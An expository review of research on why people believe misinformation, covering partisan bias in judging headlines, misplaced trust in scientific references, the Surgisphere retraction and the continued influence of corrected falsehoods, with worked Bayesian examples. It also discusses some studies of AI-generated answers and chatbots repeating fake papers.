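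The effect of politics was smaller than the invented example suggests. Under the model's average estimates, a typical reader would call about 22% of false headlines true when they were fairly contrarian and about 32% when they were fairly congenial. For true headlines, the figures would be about 66% and 76%. Sultan and colleagues had no record of which party the headlines favoured in 16 of the experiments, so they used the language model GPT-4 to classify them. Where they could compare its classifications with existing ones, the two matched 88% of the time. Random classification errors would tend to hide an effect of politics rather than create one.

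Smaller studies find a similar effect on the threshold for belief but slightly different effects on discernment. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, which tested statements by politicians, political fit raised people's general readiness to believe a statement by about 0.66 and improved their discernment by about 0.08. This is evidence that politics affects discernment, but by making false claims that fit people's politics easier, rather than harder, to tell from the truth.

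Hubeny and colleagues had 274 Democrats and Republicans judge 80 headlines, and found that their threshold for judging a headline true was 0.66 lower on the c scale when it fit their politics. When the researchers split the headlines into two halves, people with a wider gap on one half believed more of the false headlines that fit their politics in the other half, and fewer of the false ones that went against their politics. None of 15 personality and thinking-style measures was reliably related to the size of the gap across this study and a second one about COVID-19 vaccines.

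A claim can also fit a reader's politics because of who makes it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes research in which conservatives and liberals each rated misinformation from their own side's sources as more accurate than the other group did. This was at least partly because each group found its own side's sources more credible. Evidence is mixed on whether showing a source helps people spot falsehoods. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true claims from false ones in experiments that displayed a source, while Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference.

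### Analytical thinkers and familiar headlines

Sultan and colleagues also measured analytical thinking, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Strong analytical thinkers were better at telling true claims from false ones and more inclined to say "false". But a claim's political fit shifted their threshold for calling it false more than it shifted other people's. This resembles Kahan's disputed claim about numerate people. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small, and they acknowledge that large, representative studies have not found it. Hubeny and colleagues found no significant link between scores on the same kind of puzzle and the partisan gap.

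Even if the effect is real, strong analytical thinkers are still harder to fool than weak ones. The model's combined estimates imply that a strong analytical thinker would believe about a quarter of false headlines that fit her politics, and a weak one about 40%. Politics sway the strong thinker slightly more, but she is much less likely to believe false headlines in general.

Familiarity complicates all of these results. In the six experiments that measured it, people were far more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. People probably see more headlines that fit their politics than headlines that don't, so Sultan and colleagues concede that the effect of politics could be partly, or even entirely, an effect of familiarity. If so, people could come to accept a false claim because it is repeated where they already spend time, even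 if they have no wish to believe it.

### Too trusting or too doubtful?

Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of contrarian news, rather than gullible about congenial news. They estimated a scepticism bias of 0.58 for contrarian news and −0.20 for congenial news. The negative estimate suggests a lean towards gullibility, but its interval, from −0.42 to 0.01, just included zero.

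That is weak evidence that people aren't gullible. The interval lies almost entirely below zero, as we would expect if people were somewhat too trusting and there were slightly too few studies to establish it.

The zero point, where people underrate true news by exactly as much as they overrate false news, can also shift with the design of an experiment. Across the whole review, studies that used a 4-point answer scale found a skepticism bias of 0.51, while those with a 7-point scale found almost none. Participants were also more skeptical of headlines shown with a picture and an opening line than of headlines in plain text. The gap between congenial and contrarian news is more reliable, because participants rated both kinds under the same conditions. To learn which kind people treat unusually, researchers would need to compare both with politically neutral headlines, as Pfänder and Altay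 recommend.

A persuader does better with a falsehood that fits the reader's politics under either reading, but how to help readers depends on which reading is right. If readers doubt the other side too much, teaching them to distrust news that suits their politics could make them give up true beliefs without making them any fairer.

### Headlines nobody has checked

Nearly all of these experiments took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so they left out falsehoods that nobody had checked. These could well be harder to recognise, because fact-checkers are more likely to pick blatant falsehoods, and participants may have already heard that the famous ones are false.

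Choosing headlines more carefully doesn't fully solve this. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, drew 80 news items at random from 775,282 Google News articles and 710 items that fact-checkers had reviewed, then showed them to 1,393 Americans. Participants gave more credit to items that fit their politics, whether the items were true or false. But all 40 Google News items were true, so all 31 false items still came from the fact-checked set.

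Pfänder and Altay point to three American studies, with 10,170 participants, that collected headlines as news outlets published them and had their accuracy judged afterwards. Participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those in the rest of the review, and they erred towards believing too much. So the general finding that people are too sceptical may depend on using falsehoods that fact-checkers have already caught. However, these results don't separate headlines that fit the reader's politics from those that don't.

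Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, came closest to testing unchecked false claims that fit the reader's politics. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, summarised each in the length of a tweet, and rewrote half of them to contradict the evidence. Participants were unlikely to have seen any of these claims before. In the first of three studies, participants who received a flat fee judged 52.1% of false claims to be true when the claims fit their politics, compared with 26.2% when the claims went against their politics. For true claims, the figures were 68.1% and 40.0%.

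With those percentages, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.4 for both congenial and contrarian claims, a third of the average that Sultan and colleagues found. The thresholds differ by about 0.7. People had great trouble spotting these falsehoods whichever side the claims favoured, so politics could easily sway their answers. A reversed journal finding isn't typical disinformation, and the participants were paid online workers rather than a cross-section of Americans. Still, the result suggests that experiments with fact-checked headlines correctly find equal discernment for both kinds of claim but greatly overestimate how much discernment people have.

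### Being asked whether it's true

Asking participants in an experiment "Is this accurate?" prompts some scrutiny, but nobody asks the driver that as she scrolls through the Mill Road forum. Pfänder and Altay accept that the question may have improved participants' discernment, and that people browsing social media may be less discerning and perhaps less sceptical too.

Researchers can approximate careless reading by hurrying people. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who had less time were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more likely to call headlines true overall. If ordinary scrolling has the same effect, experiments without time pressure overstate how well people tell true headlines from false ones, though they may still accurately measure people's overall tendency to call headlines true. However,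 the hurried participants still knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, which someone looking for gossip or a laugh may not be thinking about.

Stein and colleagues instead paid participants for accuracy. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they accepted fewer false claims that fit their politics (41.8%, down from 52.1%) but about as many that went against their politics (25.2%, compared with 26.2%). In the second study, raising the stakes to $1.50 still left about 78% of the overall partisan gap. In the third, answering "false" never cost anything, so participants could safely choose it when unsure. Even when wrongly calling a claim true cost $1.50 and rightly doing so earned only 50 cents, more than half of the partisan gap on false claims remained.

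Stein and colleagues interpret the part that disappeared as insincerity, meaning that some people had endorsed claims they didn't really believe. It could equally be that people examined the claims more carefully when they were paid to be right. Both explanations fit the finding that payment mainly reduced belief in falsehoods that fit people's politics. Neither insincerity nor carelessness easily explains the larger part that remained, so most of these participants seem to have believed what they said.

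### Adding an AI credibility score

Software that rates each claim might help readers whose politics bias their judgment. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* tested this with 76 people at Luiss, a university in Rome. Participants gave their views on foreign policy, immigration, the economy and LGBT rights, then judged three rounds of ten short news items and were paid for correct answers. Each round had seven true items and three false ones. People had written the false items in the first round, and ChatGPT wrote those in the second and third, though participants didn't know this. In the third round, participants also saw an estimate from xAI's chatbot Grok of the probability that each item was true, but they knew only that it came from an AI.

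Accuracy was 81.8%, 83.8% and 80.4% in the three rounds, with no significant differences. The AI-written falsehoods were no harder to spot, and the credibility score didn't help.

Participants made more mistakes when their politics favoured the wrong answer. Manghi scored each item from −1 to 1 according to how strongly the participant's own views pulled towards the wrong answer, which could mean accepting a congenial falsehood or rejecting an unwelcome truth. Across the 2,277 answers, each one-point rise in that score was associated with an error rate 7.8 percentage points higher. The difference was 6.3 points in the first round and more than doubled, growing by 8.9 points, in the third, when the AI's verdict was on the screen. Between the second and third rounds, wrong rejections of true items rose from 8.3% to 12.3% of all answers, just short of statistical significance, while wrong acceptances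 of false items barely changed.

Manghi suggests that the score made people warier, mainly of news they disliked. Other features of the design could also explain the result, because everyone did the rounds in the same order and each round used different items. LGBT issues, on which participants' views varied most, made up 36% of the third round but 18% of the first and 7% of the second. The result hardly changed when Manghi adjusted for topic, but the adjustment accounts only for some topics being harder than others, not for politics swaying people more on some topics. An experiment that randomly showed the same items with or without the score could test whether the AI's verdict made partisanship worse.

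## Can trust in science make people easier to mislead?

People who trust science are more likely to believe a false article when it quotes scientists. But in the experiments that showed this, even then they believed it no more than people who distrust science did. Those who distrust science tended to believe the article regardless of whom it quoted.

On Mill Road, the resident tried this tactic, an example of the second route, by citing a university's roadside sensors to the campaigner.

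### Scientists or activists as the source

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested the tactic in four experiments. In the first, 532 Americans recruited online read an article about the "Valza Virus", which the researchers had made up. According to the article, the US government had created the virus in a laboratory and hidden its role. About half the participants read a version that quoted scientists at prominent universities, who said their own studies proved this, and the rest read one that quoted activists. Participants voted on whether to email the article to a current-affairs class, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with descriptions of it such as credible, convincing and probably true. They then answered questions about their trust in science.

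The second experiment repeated the first with 472 people sampled to resemble the US population. The third, with 605 people, used material from real websites claiming that genetically modified (GM) foods cause tumours and that the company Monsanto had covered this up. Its scientific version described an animal study that a journal had published and later retracted.

The table shows the average belief that the researchers' models predict for readers whose trust in science is one standard deviation above (high) or below (low) the mean.

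| Experiment | High trust, with scientific references | High trust, without | Low trust, with scientific references | Low trust, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valza Virus | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2. Valza Virus, representative sample | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3. GM foods | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Scientific references raised belief by 0.6 to 0.9 points among high-trust readers and by at most 0.2 points among low-trust readers. O'Brien and colleagues pooled the three experiments and estimated an effect of 0.50 standard deviations for high-trust readers and 0.06 for low-trust readers. They could not distinguish the low-trust effect from zero. The interaction, or how much the effect depended on trust, was 0.27 on a standardised scale (95% interval 0.05 to 0.49), which is small by the usual convention.

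Willingness to share followed the same pattern in two of the experiments. With references, the predicted percentage of high-trust readers who voted to share the virus article rose from 59% to 76%, and for the GM article it rose from 49% to 78%. Around 90% of low-trust readers voted to share each article, with or without references.

The evidence is weakest in the second experiment, which had the most representative sample. Trust did not significantly change the effect of references on sharing in that experiment. In the simpler statistical model that O'Brien and colleagues preferred, trust did significantly change the effect of references on belief (p = 0.024), but it did not in their full model, which allowed for more combinations of trust, references and knowledge of research methods (p = 0.137).

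### What low-trust readers believed

These results give little reason to distrust science. When the article quoted activists, high-trust readers averaged just below the scale's midpoint of 3, and low-trust readers were 0.5 to 1.0 points more convinced. Scientific references closed nearly all of that gap in the virus experiments and about half of it in the GM experiment. High-trust readers lost much of the protection associated with trust in science, but they never became more credulous than low-trust readers. Warren (2021) writes in *People who trust science are less likely to fall for misinformation* that people with low trust tended to believe the conspiracy theories regardless of their content.

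One reason may be that the articles fit what low-trust readers already believed. The trust questionnaire asked whether scientists intentionally keep their work secret, and someone who thinks they do already has some reason to believe in a secret laboratory. If so, low-trust readers accepted the false conclusion because it fit their views, without needing a professor to endorse it, while high-trust readers found it less plausible and believed it only when a source they respected vouched for it.

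Careless answering is another possible explanation. Agreeing with five of the eight trust questions signalled distrust, while agreeing with any of the belief questions signalled belief. A participant who ticked "agree" for every question would score 2.75 for trust, below the first experiment's average of 3.25, and 4 for belief, whichever article they were shown. That person would look distrustful and gullible but may not have been reading. In the second experiment, 173 of 645 people failed a check that asked them to type "yes" in a box, and a survey error left the third experiment without a usable check. O'Brien and colleagues excluded the people who failed and adjusted for participants' knowledge of research methods, which should have removed some of the remaining carelessness. The rest could still have inflated the belief of low-trust readers and hidden any effect the references had on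 them.

The experiments also could not show whether trust helps people accept true claims, because every article was false. Someone who gives extra weight to scientists' claims about viruses will usually be right to do so, and O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which people who trusted science were also more willing to accept accurate scientific claims. To find out whether trust makes people worse judges overall, researchers would have to show them true and false articles, each with and without references.

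The topics also limit the findings. Nobody could look up the Valza Virus, and both stories alleged a conspiracy. A more ordinary false claim, such as one that exaggerates a vitamin's benefits, might not divide trusting and distrustful readers in the same way.

### Knowing how research works

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well participants understood scientific methods (their "methodological literacy"). In one question, participants had to choose which of four options was the best evidence that an exercise dumbbell gave people "incredible strength", as its makers promised. The right answer was a comparison with people who had used ordinary dumbbells. Participants who did better on the test believed the false articles less in all three experiments and were less willing to share them.

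In the GM experiment, however, scientific references raised belief *more* among people who did well on the test. The researchers had not predicted this, and it did not recur in the virus experiments, so it could be chance. It appeared with only one of the two GM articles, which described a peer-reviewed experiment in detail. Methodological training teaches people to look for an experiment and for peer review, and the article included both. It did not mention that the study had been retracted, which readers could have discovered by looking up the paper but not by judging the study from the article's description.

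### Reminders to think critically

The fourth experiment tried to change how people read the GM article. Before seeing a version of it, some participants gave three examples of people needing to think for themselves rather than blindly trust the media or other sources. Others gave three examples of science benefiting humanity, and a control group named three unusual landscapes.

Among the 382 people who passed the attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the reminder of science's benefits and 3.54 after the landscapes. The critical-thinking reminder lowered belief significantly compared with the landscapes, but not compared with the science reminder. When the researchers included people who had failed the check, the critical-thinking reminder lowered belief significantly compared with both. The science reminder did not change belief significantly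 compared with the landscapes in either analysis.

The critical reminder worked about equally well whether or not the article cited scientists, so it did not specifically counter misplaced trust. It may have made people warier of everything rather than better at telling true claims from false ones, and the experiment could not distinguish the two because it included no true article.

This was the only experiment designed to change trust rather than just measure it. If trust in science causes the vulnerability, reminding people of science's benefits should have made the article that cited scientists more believable, but the results did not clearly show this. Perhaps three examples of useful science are too few to change a long-held attitude. Until someone finds a way to change it, the first three experiments show only that people who trust science respond more to scientific references. Some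 other difference between them and low-trust readers may be the reason.

### Scientific packaging in later studies

*Alternative science against the corrupt elites* (Kuru and Zhang, 2026) used real topics. In the study, 900 adults in Singapore read either the rules of baseball, as a control, or a false message about COVID-19 vaccines or GM foods. Some of the false messages used plain language, while others had a formal tone, a structured argument, invented statistics and a table of results. These features raised credibility by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.38 standard deviations. Readers found the false messages with these features about as credible as the baseball rules, and the plain ones less credible.

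Behaviour changed less. Compared with the control group, people who read the packaged GM message thought GM foods were riskier and were less willing to eat them. The vaccine messages had no significant effect on how risky people thought vaccines were or on whether they intended to get vaccinated.

Half the false messages ended with a paragraph that accused the media and drug companies of censoring the facts, in heated language with capital letters and exclamation marks. Kuru and Zhang had expected this paragraph to help, but when it was included, the scientific packaging no longer made a message significantly more credible than a plain one. The capitals and exclamation marks may have put readers off more than the accusation did. All the articles in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments alleged a cover-up, so those experiments may understate how much scientific references can help a falsehood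 that sounds calm.

The Singapore experiment did not repeat the test of trust in science. Its closest measure was "scientific populism", the belief that self-serving elites control science and silence dissent. The results were inconsistent between topics, and Kuru and Zhang call them provisional. They also found that packaging without the accusation made vaccines seem riskier to people who were confident in their ability with numbers. The effect was small, but it suggests that this confidence does little to protect people from invented statistics.

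A person's idea of how science works may matter as much as their trust in it. D'Errico and Yasseri (2026), in *What they don't tell you about conspiracy theories*, surveyed 843 US residents. People were more likely to believe conspiracy theories if they saw scientific progress as the work of lone geniuses who overturn the consensus, or if they got their science from informal sources such as podcasts and documentaries. Someone who expects the mocked outsider to be right may take experts' rejection of a claim as evidence for it.

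In *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* (2026), the same two researchers worry that people can trust science and still believe almost anything that sounds scientific. Their results partly contradict this. The lone-genius view was linked to much more conspiracy belief among people with low or moderate trust in scientists, but had almost no link to it among those who trusted scientists most. The survey can't show what caused what, since people who already believe conspiracy theories may seek out podcasts that feature those theories.

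D'Errico and Yasseri also describe an analysis of 8.7 million Twitter posts that shared fact-checked stories. Posts that mentioned scientists, universities or studies spread further, especially when the content had low accuracy and the users leaned right. American surveys generally find less trust in scientists on the right, so scientific language probably also appeals to some people who don't trust scientists.

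### The Surgisphere study

Doctors and health officials rely on published research too, and in 2020 a paper based on records that nobody could verify misled many of them. On 22 May, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, malaria drugs that doctors were then giving to COVID-19 patients. Mandeep Mehra, a Harvard cardiologist, and three co-authors described about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. All the data came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by co-author Sapan Desai. The paper reported that patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine had about a third higher risk of dying in hospital, after adjustment for differences between patients.

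Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial. France stopped hospitals from prescribing the drug for COVID-19 outside trials. In Britain, investigators on the large RECOVERY trial asked its independent monitors to examine the trial's own results, and continued on the monitors' advice.

On 28 May, more than 100 researchers and doctors sent an open letter to the authors and the journal. They asked, among other things, why the paper didn't name any of the hospitals or include data or code. *The Guardian* reported that the study counted 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere then refused to give its full records to independent reviewers, and on 4 June, 13 days after publication, the other three authors retracted the paper. The World Health Organization had restarted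 its trial the day before.

The finding fit what many doctors expected. They knew that hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heart's rhythm, and many distrusted the enthusiasm for it, which President Trump had encouraged. This may be why editors and reviewers did not insist on seeing the data, but nobody has shown this. The journal's reputation, the study's apparent size and the hurry of the pandemic could each explain the lapse. Pausing a trial after a report of extra deaths is also a reasonable precaution, even for someone who only half believes the report.

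The paper was exposed quickly, which is evidence against the idea that such claims escape scrutiny, at least when experts are watching and the stakes are high. Some of the people behind the open letter worked on a hydroxychloroquine trial that the paper had interrupted, so they had good reason to look for evidence against it, as did the students in the Wason experiments who tested a rule implying that they would die early.

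A second paper using Surgisphere's data lasted longer. Published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, it found that common blood-pressure drugs did not make death from COVID-19 more likely. Its authors retracted it after 34 days, on the same day as the *Lancet* paper, and it seems to have drawn little public criticism until the *Lancet* paper drew attention to the company. Its finding was more reassuring than the *Lancet* paper's, but it also halted no trials, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a welcome finding from that of low stakes.

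A claim can also keep spreading after experts reject it. D'Errico and Yasseri describe two Italian researchers, a chemist and a radar specialist, who announced in March 2025 that satellite radar had revealed a city up to two kilometres beneath an Egyptian pyramid. Archaeologists quickly dismissed the claim, because such radar can't detect anything more than a few metres underground. In January 2026, the radar specialist presented the claim at length on Joe Rogan's podcast, to an audience of millions.

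### AI text that looks scientific

AI makes the scientific packaging that Kuru and Zhang tested easy to produce, but experiments so far provide only indirect evidence about what happens when AI-written text imitates scientific sources.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether references alone affect trust. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked a website ten of their own questions. It returned short ChatGPT answers with no links, one link or five, and participants rated how much they trusted each answer. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random, unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions. Even random links raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five links raised trust no more than one did.

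Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, although hovering over a link was enough to reveal its address. They put less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust, but finding an irrelevant link also gives a reader good reason to lose trust. The links led to ordinary web pages rather than scientific papers, and the answers weren't designed to mislead. Still, the experiment shows that a reference can add credibility without supporting the claim, and that most readers won't notice.

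Knowing that an AI wrote an article may not protect readers from being misled by it either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI.

AI systems can also pick up fake science and repeat it. A researcher at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two bogus papers about it online. The papers included references to Starfleet Academy and Sideshow Bob from *The Simpsons*. Reuther (2026) reports in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* that major chatbots were confidently diagnosing people with the condition within weeks. Peer-reviewed articles later cited the bogus papers, and Reuther suspects that some researchers had used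 AI to find references and never read them.

References made up by AI systems are also entering the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, found citations of nonexistent works scattered across many papers. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. Looking up these references would show that the works don't exist, but the same check would not have exposed bixonimania, because the papers about it did exist and other papers cited them. A reader would have had to open them and read as far as the mention of Starfleet Academy.

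## Are corrections weaker when the falsehood fits the audience's views?

Corrections usually reduce belief in falsehoods that fit people's politics. Most experiments that compared these with falsehoods that went against people's politics found that corrections worked about equally well on both. People whose politics fit the falsehood still tend to believe it more than others do after a correction, because they believed it more to begin with.

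On Mill Road, the driver could accept every figure in the council's reply, lower her estimate by as much as the campaigner lowers his, and still think the lanes have probably made the air worse.

### The warehouse fire

The continued-influence effect takes its name from work by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Researchers usually cite their 1994 article, but *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) had already described similar experiments. Students read roughly 13 short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early message blamed a short circuit in a closet, and another reported that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, the police announced that the closet had been empty.

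The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. In an experiment with 61 students, those who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that fitted the paint and gas story. Students who never read a correction gave 3.88, which was not significantly more. Yet 80% of the corrected students recalled the correction. The falsehood appeared mainly in answers to indirect questions. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas.

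Just thinking of paint did not produce these answers. Some students instead read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered this, but they gave an average of only 1.13 such answers.

Johnson and Seifert argue that the false detail holds the story together, because the reader builds a mental model of the fire in which the paint and gas caused the smoke, explosions and fumes. The correction leaves those facts without a cause, so the reader keeps using the old one. Their experiment with another 81 students supports this. Students who learned only that the closet was empty gave 4.14 answers on average that fitted the paint and gas story. Those who also learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags gave 2.60, close to the 2.10 from students who had read about the rags and never heard of the paint. The better explanation did not erase the old one, though.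 Students who had both the correction and the rags still mentioned the paint or gas about three times each.

At least one close replication has found the same effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, translated the fire story into French and tested it on 44 people. They also describe an earlier online version in which the comparison group never read the falsehood but did read a denial that mentioned paint and gas cylinders. That group brought up the paint as often as the people who had read the falsehood. The correction may have worked completely, or the denial may have put the idea into the comparison group's heads.

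### A gap in the story or a lapse of memory?

Psychologists call Johnson and Seifert's explanation the model-updating account. The main alternative is the retrieval-failure account, in which the reader stores both the falsehood and the correction. A question about the explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, but recalling that the closet was empty takes effort, and sometimes the reader fails.

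*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment designed so that the two accounts predict different results. In it, 435 people read a report about dead fish that had forced a waterworks to stop taking water from a river. One reporter accused a drug company of dumping chemicals, and another later stated that there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of errors. Some participants learned this just before reading each statement, and others only after reading it and answering questions about what it meant.

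About 45 minutes later, participants who had known the reporters' records in advance relied more on the accusation if a journalist had made it, and less if a journalist had retracted it. Records that participants learned afterwards made no difference, even though they could still have helped people decide which statement to rely on. This favours the model-updating account, since credibility mattered only while people were forming their understanding of events. But the delay may also have given people time to forget which reporter was which, and Hey and colleagues found some effects that model updating alone could not explain.

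When a persuader borrows a trusted name, it matters when the reader learns that the source is unreliable. If the campaigner trusts the parents' clean-air group when he reads its post, learning a week later that the group is unreliable may do little to undo the post's effect, because its claim is already part of what he believes about Mill Road.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tested a simple version of retrieval failure, in which an accusation still does harm because people forget its refutation. In two experiments, Americans read mock social media posts that accused fictional politicians of misconduct and then refuted the accusation. Participants rated these politicians 0.56 and 0.50 standard deviations lower than politicians who had not been accused, and some of the harm remained two days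 later. The differences were still 0.33 and 0.41 among politicians for whom participants could later identify exactly which posts they had seen. Forgetting the refutation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although this analysis excluded many participants. Memory may still contribute, because after a delay people remembered accusations better than refutations.

Both accounts suggest how a falsehood that fits a person's views could be harder to correct, even if the person has no wish to believe it. The dirty-air claim fits much else the driver believes about Mill Road, such as the queues and the secretive council, so giving it up leaves her with more to explain. She has probably also heard it more often, which would make it come to mind more easily. Motivated reasoning adds a third possibility, that she understands and remembers the correction but rejects it.

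### How much influence remains?

Reviews that pool many experiments agree that corrections work and that some of the falsehood's influence remains, but they disagree widely about how much of it remains. In *Debunking* (2017), Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections had a large effect, reducing the falsehood's influence by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but a large effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. This remaining effect was larger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the falsehood.

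*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had a remaining effect of r = −0.05 after correction. That is about 0.1 standard deviations, at most a seventh of the earlier estimate, and was barely statistically significant. The two reviews used different sets of experiments, and their estimates are so far apart that neither average reliably predicts how well a correction will work against a particular falsehood.

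Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview, were coherent, or came from whoever had spread the falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. A correction has most of these disadvantages when the falsehood fits its audience's views, comes from a page they trust, and is repeated among friends before anyone replies.

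*Fact-Checking* (2020), another pooled analysis, found a similar pattern. Fact-checks improved the accuracy of political beliefs by 0.29 standard deviations on average, but people's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially weakened this effect.

These are mostly comparisons between studies, though, and studies of falsehoods that fit the audience's views may differ from the others in topic, wording or participants. People's prior beliefs can also make an effective correction look weak.

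### Equal corrections, unequal beliefs

In the earlier example of the unfamiliar news page, the page's report raised the driver's probability for the dirty-air claim from 80% to 90% and the campaigner's from 20% to 37%. Suppose the council then publishes its readings, and both readers think it would be six times as likely to publish such readings if the claim were false as if it were true. Bayes' rule divides each reader's odds by six. The driver's odds fall from about 9.3 to 1.6, a probability of 61%, and the campaigner's fall from 0.58 to 0.10, or 9%.

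Her belief has dropped by 29 percentage points and his by 28. Both now believe the claim less than they did before the page reported it, so neither shows continued influence. Yet she still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, while he thinks it is almost certainly false.

The size of the drop can also mislead. The table shows how the same two readers respond to a weaker or a stronger correction. In each case, both readers give the correction the same weight.

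| How much likelier the correction is if the claim is false | Driver | Her drop | Campaigner | His drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90% → 82% | 8 points | 37% → 23% | 14 points |
| 6 times | 90% → 61% | 29 points | 37% → 9% | 28 points |
| 15 times | 90% → 38% | 52 points | 37% → 4% | 33 points |

The driver and the campaigner treat the evidence in exactly the same way every time, but they move by different amounts because weak evidence hardly moves someone near 90%, and someone near zero has little room left to fall. After the weak correction, a researcher might think the driver was resisting it, since she moved only a little over half as far as the campaigner. After the strong one, she would look like the more open-minded of the two.

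A correction really would be weaker for her if she gave it less weight than he did. Suppose she distrusts the council and thinks it only twice as likely to publish those readings if the claim is false as if it's true, while he still thinks it six times as likely. He still ends at 9%, but she ends at 82%, slightly above the 80% she started from, so a little of the page's influence remains.

Final beliefs alone can't show whether the correction failed, so to tell these cases apart, researchers also need to know what people believed before they saw the falsehood, or to compare them with similar people who never saw it.

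### Direct tests

Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, has run several of these tests. For *Do people keep believing because they want to?* (2014), he, Lewandowsky and colleagues recruited people who scored higher or lower on a scale of racial prejudice and gave them news stories. One was about a liquor store robbery. As *Does truth matter to voters?* recounts, the report first stated that the police suspected Aboriginal Australians, and later that they no longer did. Many participants kept using the retracted detail. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language, which the report never mentioned. In another story, an Aboriginal man was a hero who had prevented a robbery.

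Prejudice affected how much people used the racial detail, but not how well the retraction worked. This may be partly because a prejudiced reader could accept that these particular robbers weren't Aboriginal without changing any opinion about Aboriginal people.

People might resist a correction more if it challenged the opinion itself. Ecker and Ang (2019), in *Political Attitudes and the Processing of Misinformation Corrections*, tested Australian students who supported a left-wing or a right-wing party, using invented stories about misconduct by politicians. Partisanship affected how the students handled the retraction, particularly when the false claim was general rather than about a single event, and when it suited conservatives. This fits the idea that people accept corrections more easily when they can keep the attitude behind the falsehood. That idea doesn't explain why mainly conservatives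 showed the effect.

A US study did not replicate this result. In *Corrections of political misinformation* (2021), Ecker, Sze and Andreotta gave 429 supporters of the Democratic or Republican party a false claim that politicians from one of the parties were more likely to embezzle money. This was again a general claim about a party, where a partisan effect should have been easiest to find. Participants' politics affected how much they relied on the claim, but the retraction worked equally well for all of them. Dividing 429 people by their own party, the party accused and whether they saw a retraction leaves no more than about 54 in each group, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

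Cohen and colleagues could not test whether falsehoods about the other side last longer, because their posts contained few party cues. They found that participants' political orientation made no difference to how much a refuted accusation lowered a candidate's rating, which counts against the idea that conservatives are generally slower to accept corrections.

In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about Henry Light, a fictional politician running for re-election as a Democrat, as a Republican or with no stated party. A prosecutor accused Light of taking a bribe, and another prosecutor later said the bribe hadn't happened. Participants rated the probability of the bribe at the start, after the accusation and after the correction, so the experiment can separate a high starting belief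 from a weak correction.

At every stage, people thought the bribe more likely when Light belonged to the other party. But the accusation raised belief by a similar amount whether he was an opponent (7.9 points), an ally (7.5) or neither (8.7), and the correction brought belief back to within 3 points of its starting level in each case. Sanna and colleagues found no sign that the reader's politics changed the size of the rise or the fall.

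They also asked each participant how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to make the accusation if Light had taken the bribe, and if he hadn't. They used these answers to calculate the estimate that Bayes' rule implied for that person. After the accusation, participants raised their estimates less than the rule required, but after the correction their average did not differ significantly from the prediction. Individual estimates matched the predictions less closely, with a correlation of 0.51. At best, this shows that people reasoned consistently from their own assumptions, which could still be wrong or partisan.

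Politics did affect how people rated the accuser. Participants rated him 18 points lower than prosecutors in general when Light was from their own party, and 10 points lower when Light was from the other. The difference could reflect loyalty, or the kind of inference that led the campaigner to distrust the news page, because people who thought the bribe unlikely had reason to doubt a prosecutor who alleged it. Participants did not extend this distrust to the prosecutor who made the correction, even when the correction cleared a politician they opposed.

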